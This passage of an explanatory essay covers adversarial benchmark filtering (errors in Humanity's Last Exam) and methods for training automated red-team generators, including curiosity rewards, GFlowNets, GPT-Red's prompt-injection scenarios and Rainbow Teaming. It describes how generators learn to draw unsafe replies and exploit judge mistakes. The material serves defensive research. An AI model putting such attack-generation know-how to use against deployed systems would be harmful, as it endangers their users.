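Wrong labels don't always survive filtering, however. In a test on artificial data, Le Bras and colleagues flipped some labels, and AFLite removed most of the flipped examples. They had also planted clues to the labels in the data, which probably made the flipped labels predictable. When a question writer makes an isolated mistake, no such clues help a filter remove it.

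The same arithmetic applies to generated test cases if a developer keeps only those the judge marks as failures. If the target fails on 1% of inputs and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its good replies, about half of the recorded failures are false alarms.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a widely used current benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, began with this kind of filter (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). It has 2,500 expert-level questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, attracted by co-authorship and a $500,000 prize pool. Before an expert could submit a question, several leading models tried it, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question still qualified if one model answered correctly,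 since that could be a lucky guess.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields but didn't have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

That combination is risky because the filter kept only about 19% of the attempts. If 3% of the attempts had contained a wrong answer and the models had failed all of those, they would have made up about 16% of the questions that reached reviewers. This calculation is only an illustration, since nobody knows the original error rate and some attempts may have been revisions of the same question. Revision could make the problem worse, because a writer who keeps changing a question until every model "fails" may stop at a version that contains a mistake.

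Audits did find many problems, although they used different standards. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research lab that builds AI research agents, examined the chemistry and biology questions and concluded that published research contradicts about 29% of the answers. The Decoder covered the result in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues then reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, when they counted a question as disputed if even one reviewer dissented. They argue that this stricter process is fairer, because in several cases one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that settled the question and that others had missed. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public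 set, based on a sample of 200 questions.

A larger audit followed in February 2026. In *HLE-Verified*, a project at Alibaba, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions with help from outside experts and AI models. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689, often because they lacked the specialist knowledge. Some revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect scores, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers.

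Their results allow an estimate of how many revisions did affect scoring. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 10 points across all text-only questions. If those changes account for the whole rise, they must cover about 26% of the questions. The same calculation gives nearly the same figure for most of the other models. Some of the changes only fixed notation or formatting, so the share of questions whose original answer was wrong is probably lower.

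| Model | Original test | Revised test | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 got 52% of the changed questions right after the repair, but about 40% of the rest. So the repaired questions were easier than average, which suggests that many had passed the original filter because of their faults. This comparison calls for caution because the unchanged questions include the unsettled ones, some of which may also be faulty. AI models also suggested some of the repairs, which could have biased the new answers towards answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

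The errors distorted the models' scores more than their ranking. All seven models in the comparison, including two not shown here, kept the same rank after the revision, but the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shrank from 7 points to 5. The errors therefore didn't change which model scored best on HLE, but they made models look further from expert level than they were.

According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the benchmark's official leaderboard page, the organisers also removed errors that the public had reported and questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web. They settled on the current 2,500 questions in April 2025. They now maintain a separate version, HLE-Rolling, which they update with corrections. Its September 2026 release replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private reserve. This keeps the test difficult, but it selects for difficulty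 again, so any errors in the reserve matter more.

HLE-Rolling is meant for when models reach the original test's "noise ceiling", the score at which most of the remaining errors come from mistakes in the test. If 15.4% of the answers in the answer key were wrong and models never matched them, a perfect model would score 84.6%. The highest score on the leaderboard is 54.8%, which under the same assumptions would mean that the top model answered about 65% of the sound questions correctly.

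### What disappears from the test

Selection removes most of the questions on topics that the adversary already handles well. Suppose a pool has 100 questions on each of ten topics, and the adversary gets 1% wrong in each of eight topics and 40% wrong in each of the other two. The filter keeps 8 questions from the eight easy topics combined and 80 from the two hard ones. The test still covers all ten topics, but 91% of its questions come from two of them.

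Now suppose that accuracy on one of the easy topics falls from 99% to 70% in a later model. This adds about 29 errors on the original pool. The filtered test has only one question left on that topic, and the older model already got it wrong, so the test can't detect the decline.

A low score on a filtered test is weak evidence of how much a model knows overall. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), but the organisers had already removed nearly every question it could answer. Phan and colleagues say the low scores were partly by design. They attribute the few correct answers to randomness, because a model may fail a question during filtering and get it right the next time.

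A filter will also usually discard questions that a strong model fails only occasionally, even though such failures could matter a great deal to users. If a model gets a simple question wrong 3% of the time, a filter that runs each question once has only a 3% chance of keeping that one.

Current models still fail some prompts that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such prompts, including one that asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but they averaged only 85.8% on a stricter measure that required consistent success across groups of closely related prompts. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers across the benchmark involved visual perception. A test made only of questions that strong models fail would contain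 few prompts like these.

A filtered set can be varied and still cover ordinary cases poorly. When Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to a collection of photographs, the images it kept were more diverse than those it removed. The images it kept for the monarch butterfly included a cocoon, for example. Such images make the test harder, but the filtered set may contain too few ordinary pictures of butterflies to show whether a later model still recognises them.

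### The case for hard questions

Developers filter out questions that models can already answer because easy tests stop distinguishing between strong models. By early 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge. GPT-4o scored under 3% on HLE, which left plenty of room to measure progress. Other models have reached nearly 55%, and many of the gaps between models are much larger than the statistical uncertainty, which is about two points at the top of the table.

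Removing the questions that models answer correctly can widen the gap between their scores without adding evidence about which model is better. Suppose two models answer 970 and 980 of 1,000 questions correctly, and both are right on 950 of them. Removing those 950 leaves 50 questions, of which the first model gets 20 right and the second 30. Their scores change from 97% and 98% to 40% and 60%, but the difference is still ten questions, so the evidence that the second model is better hasn't changed. Adding new difficult questions, as HLE's contributors did, does provide more information. The filter is useful mainly for showing writers which of their questions are hard enough.

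### Repairs

The most direct repair is to have people check every question that survives. This takes less work than checking the whole pool, and the errors are in the surviving questions. In the example with 3% wrong answers and a model that is 90% accurate, reviewers would need to check 1,270 questions instead of 10,000 to find all 300 faulty ones. HLE shows that a five-minute check isn't enough for specialist questions. Zhai and colleagues had two expert teams propose repairs independently, then other experts chose between the proposals or combined them.

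Phang and colleagues suggest using several adversary models to avoid penalising one model in particular, and this might also make rankings more stable. They add that it would not stop the filter from favouring questions on which people disagree. Requiring every adversary to fail makes the concentration of wrong answers worse. Keeping questions that only some adversaries fail would retain more sound questions.

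Another approach is to compare models with people. Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2024), in *ADVSCORE*, propose a measure of whether a test is hard for models in particular or simply hard for everyone. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of questions and the skill of respondents together. In their version, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\beta-\theta)}},$$

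where $\beta$ is the respondent's skill, $\theta$ is the question's difficulty, and $\gamma$ is how sharply the question separates skilled respondents from unskilled ones. If skill equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. If skill is one unit higher, it is 73% with $\gamma=1$ and 95% with $\gamma=3$.

AdvScore then combines three quantities:

$$\text{AdvScore} = \mu\,(\kappa+\delta).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gap between the best human's probability of answering correctly and the best model's. The other two terms raise the score of tests whose questions separate skilled from unskilled respondents ($\kappa$) and vary in difficulty for people ($\delta$). A question with a wrong official answer contributes little to $\mu$, because people and models both tend to be marked wrong on it.

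Sung and colleagues applied AdvScore to three older datasets designed to defeat models and to their own new one. The older datasets scored 0.03, −0.01 and −0.03, so the best model did about as well on them as the best human. The new dataset scored 0.31 when people read the questions and 0.34 when they heard them. The older datasets may well have been hard for the models of their time, so a test's AdvScore needs updating as models improve.

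The method also needs many human answers. Sung and colleagues collected more than 8,000 from 165 trivia experts, which would be much harder for HLE's specialist questions. Their estimates for individual questions also look unstable. Their example difficulty values run from about −1,500 to 12,900, on a scale where a few units can separate near-certain failure from near-certain success. The averages for whole datasets are probably more reliable than those for single questions.

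None of these repairs brings back the easy questions. A developer can instead keep the whole pool, sort it by difficulty and report a separate score for each level. The developer can set the levels by counting how many of a fixed group of older models fail each question. The models under test should not belong to that group, or they will look too weak on the hard questions and too strong on the easy ones.

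In the ten-topic example, the 88 questions that the adversary failed would form the hard level and the other 912 the easy level. The later model's decline would lower its easy-level score by about three percentage points, and a breakdown by topic would show where the errors were. The hard level could still be used to compare strong models, and reviewers would know to look for wrong answers there. If running every easy question is too expensive, the developer can run a random sample from each topic and weight each sample's results by the number of questions it represents. This weighting reproduces the mix of questions in the original pool, which may differ greatly from the mix that users ask.

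## Training a generator to be both effective and varied

A filter can only choose among existing questions, but training a generator gives a developer more control because the developer decides what to reward. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, automated red teamers have often either repeated known strategies or produced a range of new attacks that don't work. Researchers have tried to make attacks both effective and varied by rewarding novelty, limiting the reward for success, giving each test its own goal, and varying the target.

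### Paying for novelty

Curiosity-driven red teaming, the method of Hong and colleagues, adds a bonus for randomness and two bonuses for novelty to the KL-penalised reward. With $r(x)$ as the judge's score and $p_0$ as the starting model, the generator maximises the average of

$$r(x) - b\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} - c\,\ln p(x) + w_1N_1(x) + w_2N_2(x).$$

The term with $c$ is the randomness bonus, which researchers call an entropy bonus. It is larger for texts that the generator is unlikely to write. Leaving novelty aside, the argument that gave the earlier formula for the best $p$ now gives

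$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)^{\,b/(b+c)}\; e^{\,r(x)/(b+c)},$$

where $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Take $b=c$, so that the first exponent is one half. If the starting model was 10,000 times less likely to write one text than another, and both earn the same reward, the trained generator is only 100 times less likely to write it. That helps when the starting model is bad at red teaming. Hong and colleagues give this as their reason for not simply raising the KL penalty. But if the starting model were equally likely to write every text, the entropy bonus would do exactly what a larger KL penalty does.

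A generator can keep sampling randomly and still produce the same few tests. The novelty terms $N_1$ and $N_2$ address this by comparing each new test with everything the generator has written since training began and lowering the reward for closer matches. One term measures similarity with Self-BLEU and the other with embeddings. The reward for a successful test therefore falls as the generator repeats it.

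Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model with 137 million parameters, as the generator and ran each method three times. When the target was also GPT-2 and had to continue a film review, curiosity-driven training drew about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning did, and its tests were much more varied. When the targets had been trained to follow instructions, its tests were more varied and also drew more toxic replies. The researchers conclude that better exploration finds more effective tests.

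Hong and colleagues also tried a method from other researchers that rewards variety in the *target's replies*, but it did little to make the tests more varied. They suggest that the tests that draw varied replies may be ones the generator has already used many times, and the reward doesn't discourage repeating them.

One weakness of the curiosity objective is that it adds the bonuses to the reward for success, so a test can earn them without succeeding. Suppose novelty runs from 0 to 1 and has a single weight $w$. A familiar pattern that succeeds 80% of the time and has a novelty of 0.2 earns $0.80 + 0.2w$. An unused pattern that succeeds 70% of the time earns more than this when $w$ exceeds 0.125, and one that succeeds 4% of the time earns more when $w$ exceeds 0.95. But when $w$ exceeds 1, so does a new text that never succeeds. A fixed weight can therefore easily recover patterns that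 are nearly as good as the best one, but for patterns that rarely work, the range between a weight that is too small and one that rewards useless novelty is very narrow.

A study's results also depend on which tests it measures. Hong and colleagues computed success and diversity over all the tests written during training, not over the output of the finished generator. A generator that moves from one pattern to another can produce a varied set of tests over the whole run, even if the tests it writes at any one time are similar. A developer gets that variety by keeping every test from training, but may not get it from the final model alone.

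### Success as a pass mark

In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) put less pressure on the generator to succeed once its tests are good enough. They see little reason to prefer a test whose reply scores 0.96 for harmfulness over one whose reply scores 0.83, because the score often reflects only the judge's confidence, and a person might find the lower-scoring reply worse. Pushing for the highest score also makes the generator more likely to exploit the judge's mistakes.

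Their generator therefore maximises randomness and novelty, still with a KL penalty, on the condition that the average harmfulness score reaches a chosen level. Let $V$ be the combined reward for variety, $S$ the average score and $\tau$ the required level. The generator maximises

$$V + \lambda\,(S-\tau),$$

while a second process adjusts the weight $\lambda$. It raises $\lambda$ as long as $S$ is too low and reduces it towards zero when $S$ is high enough. Another adjustable weight keeps the tests readable, since gibberish would otherwise be an easy source of novelty.

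The condition applies to the average, so it doesn't require each test to pass. A generator could meet a required level of 0.5 with half its tests scoring 1 and half scoring 0. The method limits the overall pressure for success, but whenever $\lambda$ is above zero, a reply that scores 0.96 still earns more than one that scores 0.83.

The adjustable weight matters most when the target is hard to attack successfully. When Zhao and colleagues attacked Llama models with stronger safety training, the success rate of curiosity-driven red teaming fell drastically because its weights are fixed. This fits the arithmetic above, since most of the available reward comes from novelty when few tests succeed.

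Zhao and colleagues also found a fault in the embedding-based novelty reward. It depends on a test's average similarity to everything in the history, so one more repetition hardly changes it when the history is long. Suppose the generator has written 10,000 tests, a typical new test has an average similarity of 0.3 to them, and one odd test has an average of only 0.1. If the generator now repeats the odd test 100 times, its average similarity rises to

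$$\frac{10{,}000\times 0.1 + 100\times 1}{10{,}100} \approx 0.109.$$

A repeated outlier still looks far more novel than a typical new test, and would for about 2,850 repetitions. Zhao and colleagues saw curiosity-trained generators repeat outliers this way in their experiments. The word-overlap reward is less vulnerable because it is based on the closest match to each run of words, but a paraphrase can still earn it.

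Their remedy is to compare a new test only with its $k$ nearest neighbours in the history:

$$N(x) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x' \in \text{nearest } k} \cos(e_x, e_{x'}).$$

With $k=10$, an unusual test earns the lowest possible novelty reward after ten repetitions, because its ten nearest neighbours are then all copies and their average similarity to it is 1. To earn more, the generator has to move to a part of the embedding space that it hasn't used much.

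Zhao and colleagues kept Hong and colleagues' settings where they could and gave each method the same number of training updates. Their method produced more varied tests than the alternatives at several levels of attack success. This is better evidence than a comparison at different success rates, where a generator might look more varied only because it had learned less. Target models they trained on these more varied tests also became more resistant to attack.

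A generator that stops searching for worse replies once the average is harmful enough is of little use to a developer who wants to know how harmful the worst reply could be. Someone also has to choose the required average score, and a judge's score of 0.5 has no fixed meaning outside that judge.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another approach uses generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward instead of maximising reward. A text with twice the reward should appear twice as often, so producing the best text too often counts as an error. Lee, Kim and colleagues proposed using GFlowNets for red teaming in 2025.

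In the earlier example with 100 kinds of question, Pattern A succeeds 80% of the time, while each of the other 99 kinds succeeds 4% of the time and exposes a different failure mode. The table gives the ideal result for each of several objectives, which real training may not reach.

| Objective | Share of pattern A | Failures in 1,000 tests | Distinct failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% | 48 | 34 |
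| In proportion to success rate | 17% | 168 | 29 |
| As varied as possible, with average success of 50% | 61% | 500 | 16 |
| In proportion to the square of the success rate | 80% | 649 | 9 |
| KL penalty with $b=0.1$ | 95% | 764 | 3 |

Sampling in proportion to the success rate more than triples the number of failures and loses only five modes. Sampling in proportion to its square gives far more failures but loses most of the modes. Every row is a different mixture of the same 100 kinds of question, so changing the objective only changes the position on a single trade-off curve between failures and modes.

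In theory, GFlowNets and KL-penalised training can produce the same generator. Ideally, KL-penalised training yields a generator that samples in proportion to $p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/b}$, and so would a GFlowNet given that expression as its reward. But ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always reach this ideal, as the experiment with bigram models showed, whereas GFlowNet training directly penalises any mismatch with the intended proportions.

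The method can only spread its output over the kinds of test it has found. Zhao and colleagues point out that Lee and colleagues started from 3,003 existing harmful prompts, and that matching probabilities to rewards gives the generator no incentive to look for kinds of test missing from that collection. They call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

Ozcam, Onen and colleagues at the Turkish telecoms company Turkcell and Yıldız Technical University followed up this work in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026). They found that the original collection was mostly hate speech and contained many near-duplicates. They removed the near-duplicates, leaving 2,500 prompts, and added 600 of their own. The generator first learned to imitate the collection, then went through GFlowNet training, and finally learned to imitate its own most successful tests.

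| Stage | Success rate | Average similarity of tests |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation only | 8% | 0.62 |
| After all three stages | 79% | 0.54 |

The tests became more effective and slightly more varied, a combination that ordinary training for success rarely achieves. The comparison measures the last two stages together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the GFlowNet. Ozcam and colleagues also didn't compare their generator with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Both models were small, with 1.7 billion parameters in the generator and 4 billion in the target.

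Ozcam and colleagues still list the high similarity as a weakness, although they argue that the harmfulness of the replies makes up for it. When they tried the tests on a larger version of the target, the English tests kept their high success rate, while the Turkish ones, which were more alike, lost much of theirs. They attribute the loss to the lower variety, though the two sets also differed in language.

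The sample tests in the paper are mostly short, direct requests on very different subjects, so much of the measured variety may come from differences in topic.

### Choosing the goals first

Beutel and colleagues treat variety of subject and variety of approach as separate problems. They provide variety of subject before training begins, by having a language model write a long list of goals or turn an existing dataset into one, as Padmakumar and colleagues later did on a larger scale. Each goal comes with an instruction for the generator and a criterion for the judge. The reward is the probability the judge assigns to "yes" when asked whether the target's reply met that criterion.

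The generator also receives a plain example of a test for each goal, and its first attempt gets a higher reward for staying close to that example. The examples rarely work, but they differ from one another, so staying close to them keeps the generated tests varied.

None of this stops the generator from putting every goal into the same template. Beutel and colleagues therefore have it make a series of attempts at each goal, five during training. Before each attempt it sees the previous ones and whether they succeeded. From the second attempt onwards, it earns a reward for being different from the most similar earlier attempt:

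$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\ \text{sim}(s_t, s_T).$$

Here $s_t$ is a vector that represents the style of attempt $t$. Comparing against only the most similar attempt avoids the dilution that Zhao and colleagues describe, because one close copy is enough to remove the reward.

To get the style vector, they collect the embeddings of the example tests for all the goals in a training batch. These vectors span a subspace, which is every direction that one can reach by combining them. The researchers treat it as the part of the embedding that represents the goal. If $P$ is the matrix that projects a vector onto that subspace, then

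$$s = e - eP,$$

which keeps only the part of the embedding $e$ that the goals can't account for.

For example, suppose an embedding has three numbers, where the first two represent the goal and the third represents the style. Two tests with unrelated goals have embeddings $(0.9, 0, 0.436)$ and $(0, 0.9, 0.436)$. Their cosine similarity is only 0.19, so they look very different. Removing the goal part leaves $(0, 0, 0.436)$ for both, and the similarity of 1 shows that they use the same style.

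An example test has a style of its own, so removing its direction from real embeddings could also remove some of the style that the measure is meant to capture.

The final reward multiplies its parts:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{div}} \times R_{\text{length}}.$$

The length term discourages padding, because Beutel and colleagues found that adding arbitrary text was an easy way to make a test look different. The example term applies only to the first attempt and the diversity term only to later ones. Because the terms are multiplied, a low score on any one sharply reduces the reward, and a test that never succeeds gets no reward, however novel it is. If success and diversity were added, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would give the same reward as two scores of 0.5. When they are multiplied, the first pair gives 0.09 and the second 0.25.

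Beutel and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 Turbo as the target and generators about the size of GPT-3.5. In one experiment, they used the generators to elicit unsafe replies from the target. They trained a generator three times with each reinforcement-learning method, then had the generators make ten attempts at each of 654 new goals. They based diversity on average cosine similarity, and higher diversity scores mean more variety.

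| Method | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prompting, no training | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Separate goals, single attempts | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Separate goals, series of attempts | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
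| Full method, rewarding style only | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |

Plain reinforcement learning almost always succeeded but produced almost no variety. The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower, and its diversity score was seven times as high, though still well below the untrained generator's. The gap in success disappears if only the best of ten attempts counts, because plain reinforcement learning and the methods with a series of attempts all succeeded on every goal.

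But "success" here means that a general moderation tool flagged the reply as unsafe. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the reply met the specific goal, the success rate was 0 for plain reinforcement learning, 1% for the curiosity method, 15% for separate goals with single attempts and 3% for the versions with a series of attempts. The generators had mostly learned to draw any reply that the moderation tool would flag, whatever the goal. The full method's 79% is therefore the rate at which it drew any unsafe reply, and those replies rarely met the goal.

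The reward probably contributed to this. For unsafe replies, Beutel and colleagues measured success by averaging the moderation score and the goal-specific score, so a generator could earn half the maximum with a perfect moderation score and nothing for the goal. Multiplying the scores, which they mention in a footnote as an alternative, is meant to prevent a generator from neglecting one of them.

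The other experiment avoided the problem because no general tool could judge the results, so only the goal-specific score counted. The generator wrote prompt injections meant to make the target do something irrelevant to the user's request, such as answer in an odd style. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained generator, and its diversity was 0.20 versus 0.23. Without the restriction to style, the success rate rose to 42%, but style diversity fell from 0.62 to 0.50. Splitting the task seems to work well when the generator can't earn its reward in any other way, but it limits the generator to goals that a person or model has listed.

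### How much the results depend on luck

The curiosity method's success rate varied greatly between runs. If 0.42 is a standard deviation, it could come from three runs with success rates near 0.93, 0.93 and 0.2. Three such runs are too few to show whether the method is less effective than the full method of Beutel and colleagues. The difference in diversity, 0.08 against 0.14, is more convincing because it is large compared with the spread in diversity between runs. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that their method also varies considerably between runs and is sensitive to small choices in the reward.

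*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) reports the same problem in a search method without a trained generator, based on 28 runs against GPT-4o-mini. The random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, mattered more than the algorithm's settings, and outcomes differed by a factor of eight. Extra rewards meant to guide the search made it worse. In one case, the search recorded 18 successes, none of them real. A result from one run of a new objective is therefore weak evidence that the objective caused it.

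Even the more convincing diversity figures need to be checked by someone who reads the attacks. The curiosity method's attacks scored as diverse but looked uniform to people. Hong and colleagues' results were more favourable, possibly because the tests differed. Beutel and colleagues measured finished generators, not everything written during training, and they chose the most probable wording at each step, which removes randomness from the output. Their target was also much harder to beat than GPT-2. Another possible reason is that the novelty reward, which is based on word overlap and embeddings, produced text that differed on those measures but still looked uniform to people.

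### Targets with different weaknesses

GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red teamer from July 2026, gets its variety partly from the models it trained against. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe training it against a collection of target models that were also learning to resist it. They started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

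In each round, the training program picks a task, a target, a harmful goal and a place for the attack, such as one search result or one email. GPT-Red can send trial attacks to the target and revise them before it submits a final version. It earns a reward only if that version succeeds and stays within the limits of the scenario. The target earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task.

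Wallace and colleagues first tried this with a single target. The generator often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, even though the target kept learning. This agrees with Tava's finding that updating the target delays narrowing but doesn't prevent it. Generators trained without also training the target did well against that target but less well against others, and they were more likely to collapse than when both were trained.

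Training against several targets can help because the best attack against one may work poorly against another. Suppose there are three targets with different weaknesses, and an attack designed for one works 90% of the time on that target and 10% of the time on each of the other two. A generator that always uses the same attack succeeds about 37% of the time on average. One that probes its target and picks the matching attack succeeds 90% of the time, so rewarding success alone favours variety.

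But if another attack works 85% of the time on all three, choosing the right attack each time gains only five percentage points. The method depends on having targets that differ, which is why Wallace and colleagues stress the value of models that are highly robust to different kinds of attack. GPT-Red may still have exploited some shared weaknesses, since the researchers report that one style of attack it discovered works reliably against a wide range of models and that they saw many variations on it.

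To check for specialised attacks, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen targets, then tried the attacks found for each target on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, so the generator was adapting to its opponent. The test doesn't show how many approaches it had for any one target, because a generator with exactly nine attacks, one per target, could produce the same result. To judge variety within a single scenario, the researchers read the attacks and found them strongly diverse. They don't report a diversity score like those of Hong or Beutel and colleagues, so nobody can compare GPT-Red's diversity with that of the other methods.

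The evidence that GPT-Red is effective is much stronger. It found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of prompt-injection scenarios it hadn't trained on, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red has missed.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, which indirectly tests how varied they were. If they had covered only a few weaknesses, the model should have stayed vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks. After training, it resisted 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, where the attack is in a user's message. On attacks, datasets and whole areas of use that the researchers had kept out of training, it resisted between 50% and 89%. The gap might exist because the training attacks missed some weaknesses. But some of these tests were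 also deliberately harder, since the researchers had trained on the weaker half of one set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, so the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty can't be separated. Errors in the automatic scoring also lower the figures somewhat.

Much of GPT-Red's range also comes from its attack scenarios, which OpenAI adapted from the tasks it uses to train its production models. They cover web browsing, email, calendars, programming and images. Each scenario specifies what GPT-Red may change and what harm it should try to cause. GPT-Red can invent new attacks within those limits, but rewarding it won't uncover failures in kinds of task that the scenarios leave out.

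## Searching category by category

A developer can also use a prepared list, such as GPT-Red's scenarios or Beutel and colleagues' goals, to divide possible test cases into categories and look for the best test in each. Each test is then compared only with others in its category, so a very effective pattern can't displace weaker tests of other kinds.

### One round on a small grid

Quality-diversity search looks for the most effective test in each of many categories. In MAP-Elites, a simple version from 2015, the developer chooses a few features of a test case, such as topic and style, and divides each feature into categories. Every combination of categories is a cell in a grid. The search stores the most effective test it has found for each cell and makes new tests by altering stored ones.

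Suppose a developer wants questions that make a chatbot give false answers, and chooses two topics and three styles. The numbers below are the judge's scores for the stored questions, from 0 for a correct answer to 1 for a completely false one.

| | Plain wording | Misspelled words | False assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Train fares | 0.20 | empty | 0.40 |

One round of the search might go like this:

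1. The program picks a stored question at random, here the one about medicines that contains a false assumption.
2. It picks a different cell to fill, here misspelled questions about train fares.
3. A language model changes the question's subject to train fares, then changes its style to misspelled words.
4. The chatbot answers the new question, and the judge gives the answer a score of 0.25.
5. The cell is empty, so the program stores the new question there.

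If the cell had already held a question with a score of 0.35, the program would have discarded the new one. The program keeps the medicines question either way.

A common measure of progress, the QD-Score, adds up the best score in each cell:

$$\text{QD-Score} = \sum_{\text{cells } c}\ \max_{x \text{ in } c}\ q(x),$$

where $q(x)$ is the judge's score for test $x$. In this round, the QD-Score rises from 1.70 to 1.95, while the average score of the stored questions falls from 0.34 to 0.325. A generator rewarded for average success would have had a reason to avoid the new question. Under the QD-Score, a weak test in an empty cell is worth something, and a second copy of the best test is worth nothing.

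### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) applied this search to red teaming. Its grid had ten categories of harm and ten styles of attack, so a full set contained 100 tests. MAP-Elites normally alters a test first, then finds which cell the result belongs to. Rainbow Teaming picks the cell first, as in the example above, so that the model that rewrites the tests can't skip whole categories. It also picks cells with weak tests more often. The judge compares the replies to the old and new tests directly, because a numerical score can't distinguish between tests that have reached its maximum.

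After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored tests succeeded against two Llama chat models, and 98% succeeded against two less robust models. These figures aren't comparable with the success rate of all the tests a generator writes, because the search keeps only the best test in each cell. With 2,000 rounds and 100 cells, each cell gets 20 attempts on average. If every attempt had a 12% chance of success, $1-0.88^{20}$, or about 92%, of the cells would end up with a successful test.

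The search also did better than two simpler versions, one that wrote every test from scratch and one that altered tests only within their own cells. Tests from one category were therefore useful starting points for tests in others.

Samvelyan and colleagues found that the grid alone didn't keep the tests varied. One prompt can fit several cells with small changes, and the search tended to reuse its most effective prompts across the grid. They therefore discarded any new test worded too similarly to the one it came from, which removed about 24% of new tests. This filter lowered the share of stored tests that succeeded from 99% to 92%, but it made the tests more varied, reducing their Self-BLEU score from 0.79 to 0.42.

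The same search works for ordinary errors. Samvelyan and colleagues looked for trivia questions that a small Llama 2 model would get wrong, using a larger one to supply the reference answers. The grid's features were topic, question word and length. Altering stored questions filled 97% of the cells, while writing each question from scratch filled 90%, and the altered questions were harder and more varied. Some of the filled cells, though, contained questions that the small model answered correctly.

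They also used 1,200 of the attacks to train a model to resist them. This cut the success rate of 300 other attacks, found in separate runs of the same search, from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the attacks the new search stored were successful. The 300 attacks came from searches against the old model, so they could not include attacks adapted to the retrained one.

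### Generators that aim at a cell

Rainbow Teaming produces a set of prompts, whereas *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* trains generators that can write new tests for any cell on request. Its grid combines 14 categories of harm with 11 styles, which makes 154 cells. Four small generators divide the styles among themselves. At each training step, a generator receives a cell to aim for, and its reward is

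$$R = P(\text{category}) \times P(\text{style}) \times \text{harmfulness}.$$

The two probabilities come from judge models and measure how well the test and the reply match the requested cell, so an effective test in the wrong cell receives little reward. Every 400 steps, the program reassigns the styles. The generators take turns, and each gets the remaining style that it already produces most often. The program keeps a separate store of past tests for each cell so that common kinds of test can't displace rare ones in the training data.

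The table gives the share of the 154 cells that each method filled, for three target models.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The comparison with Rainbow Teaming isn't quite fair because that method started from a set of prompts that filled only 11% to 13% of the cells, while the trained generators started from an improved set that filled 32% to 37%. The comparison with GFlowNets is fairer because both methods started from the same model and trained for the same number of steps.

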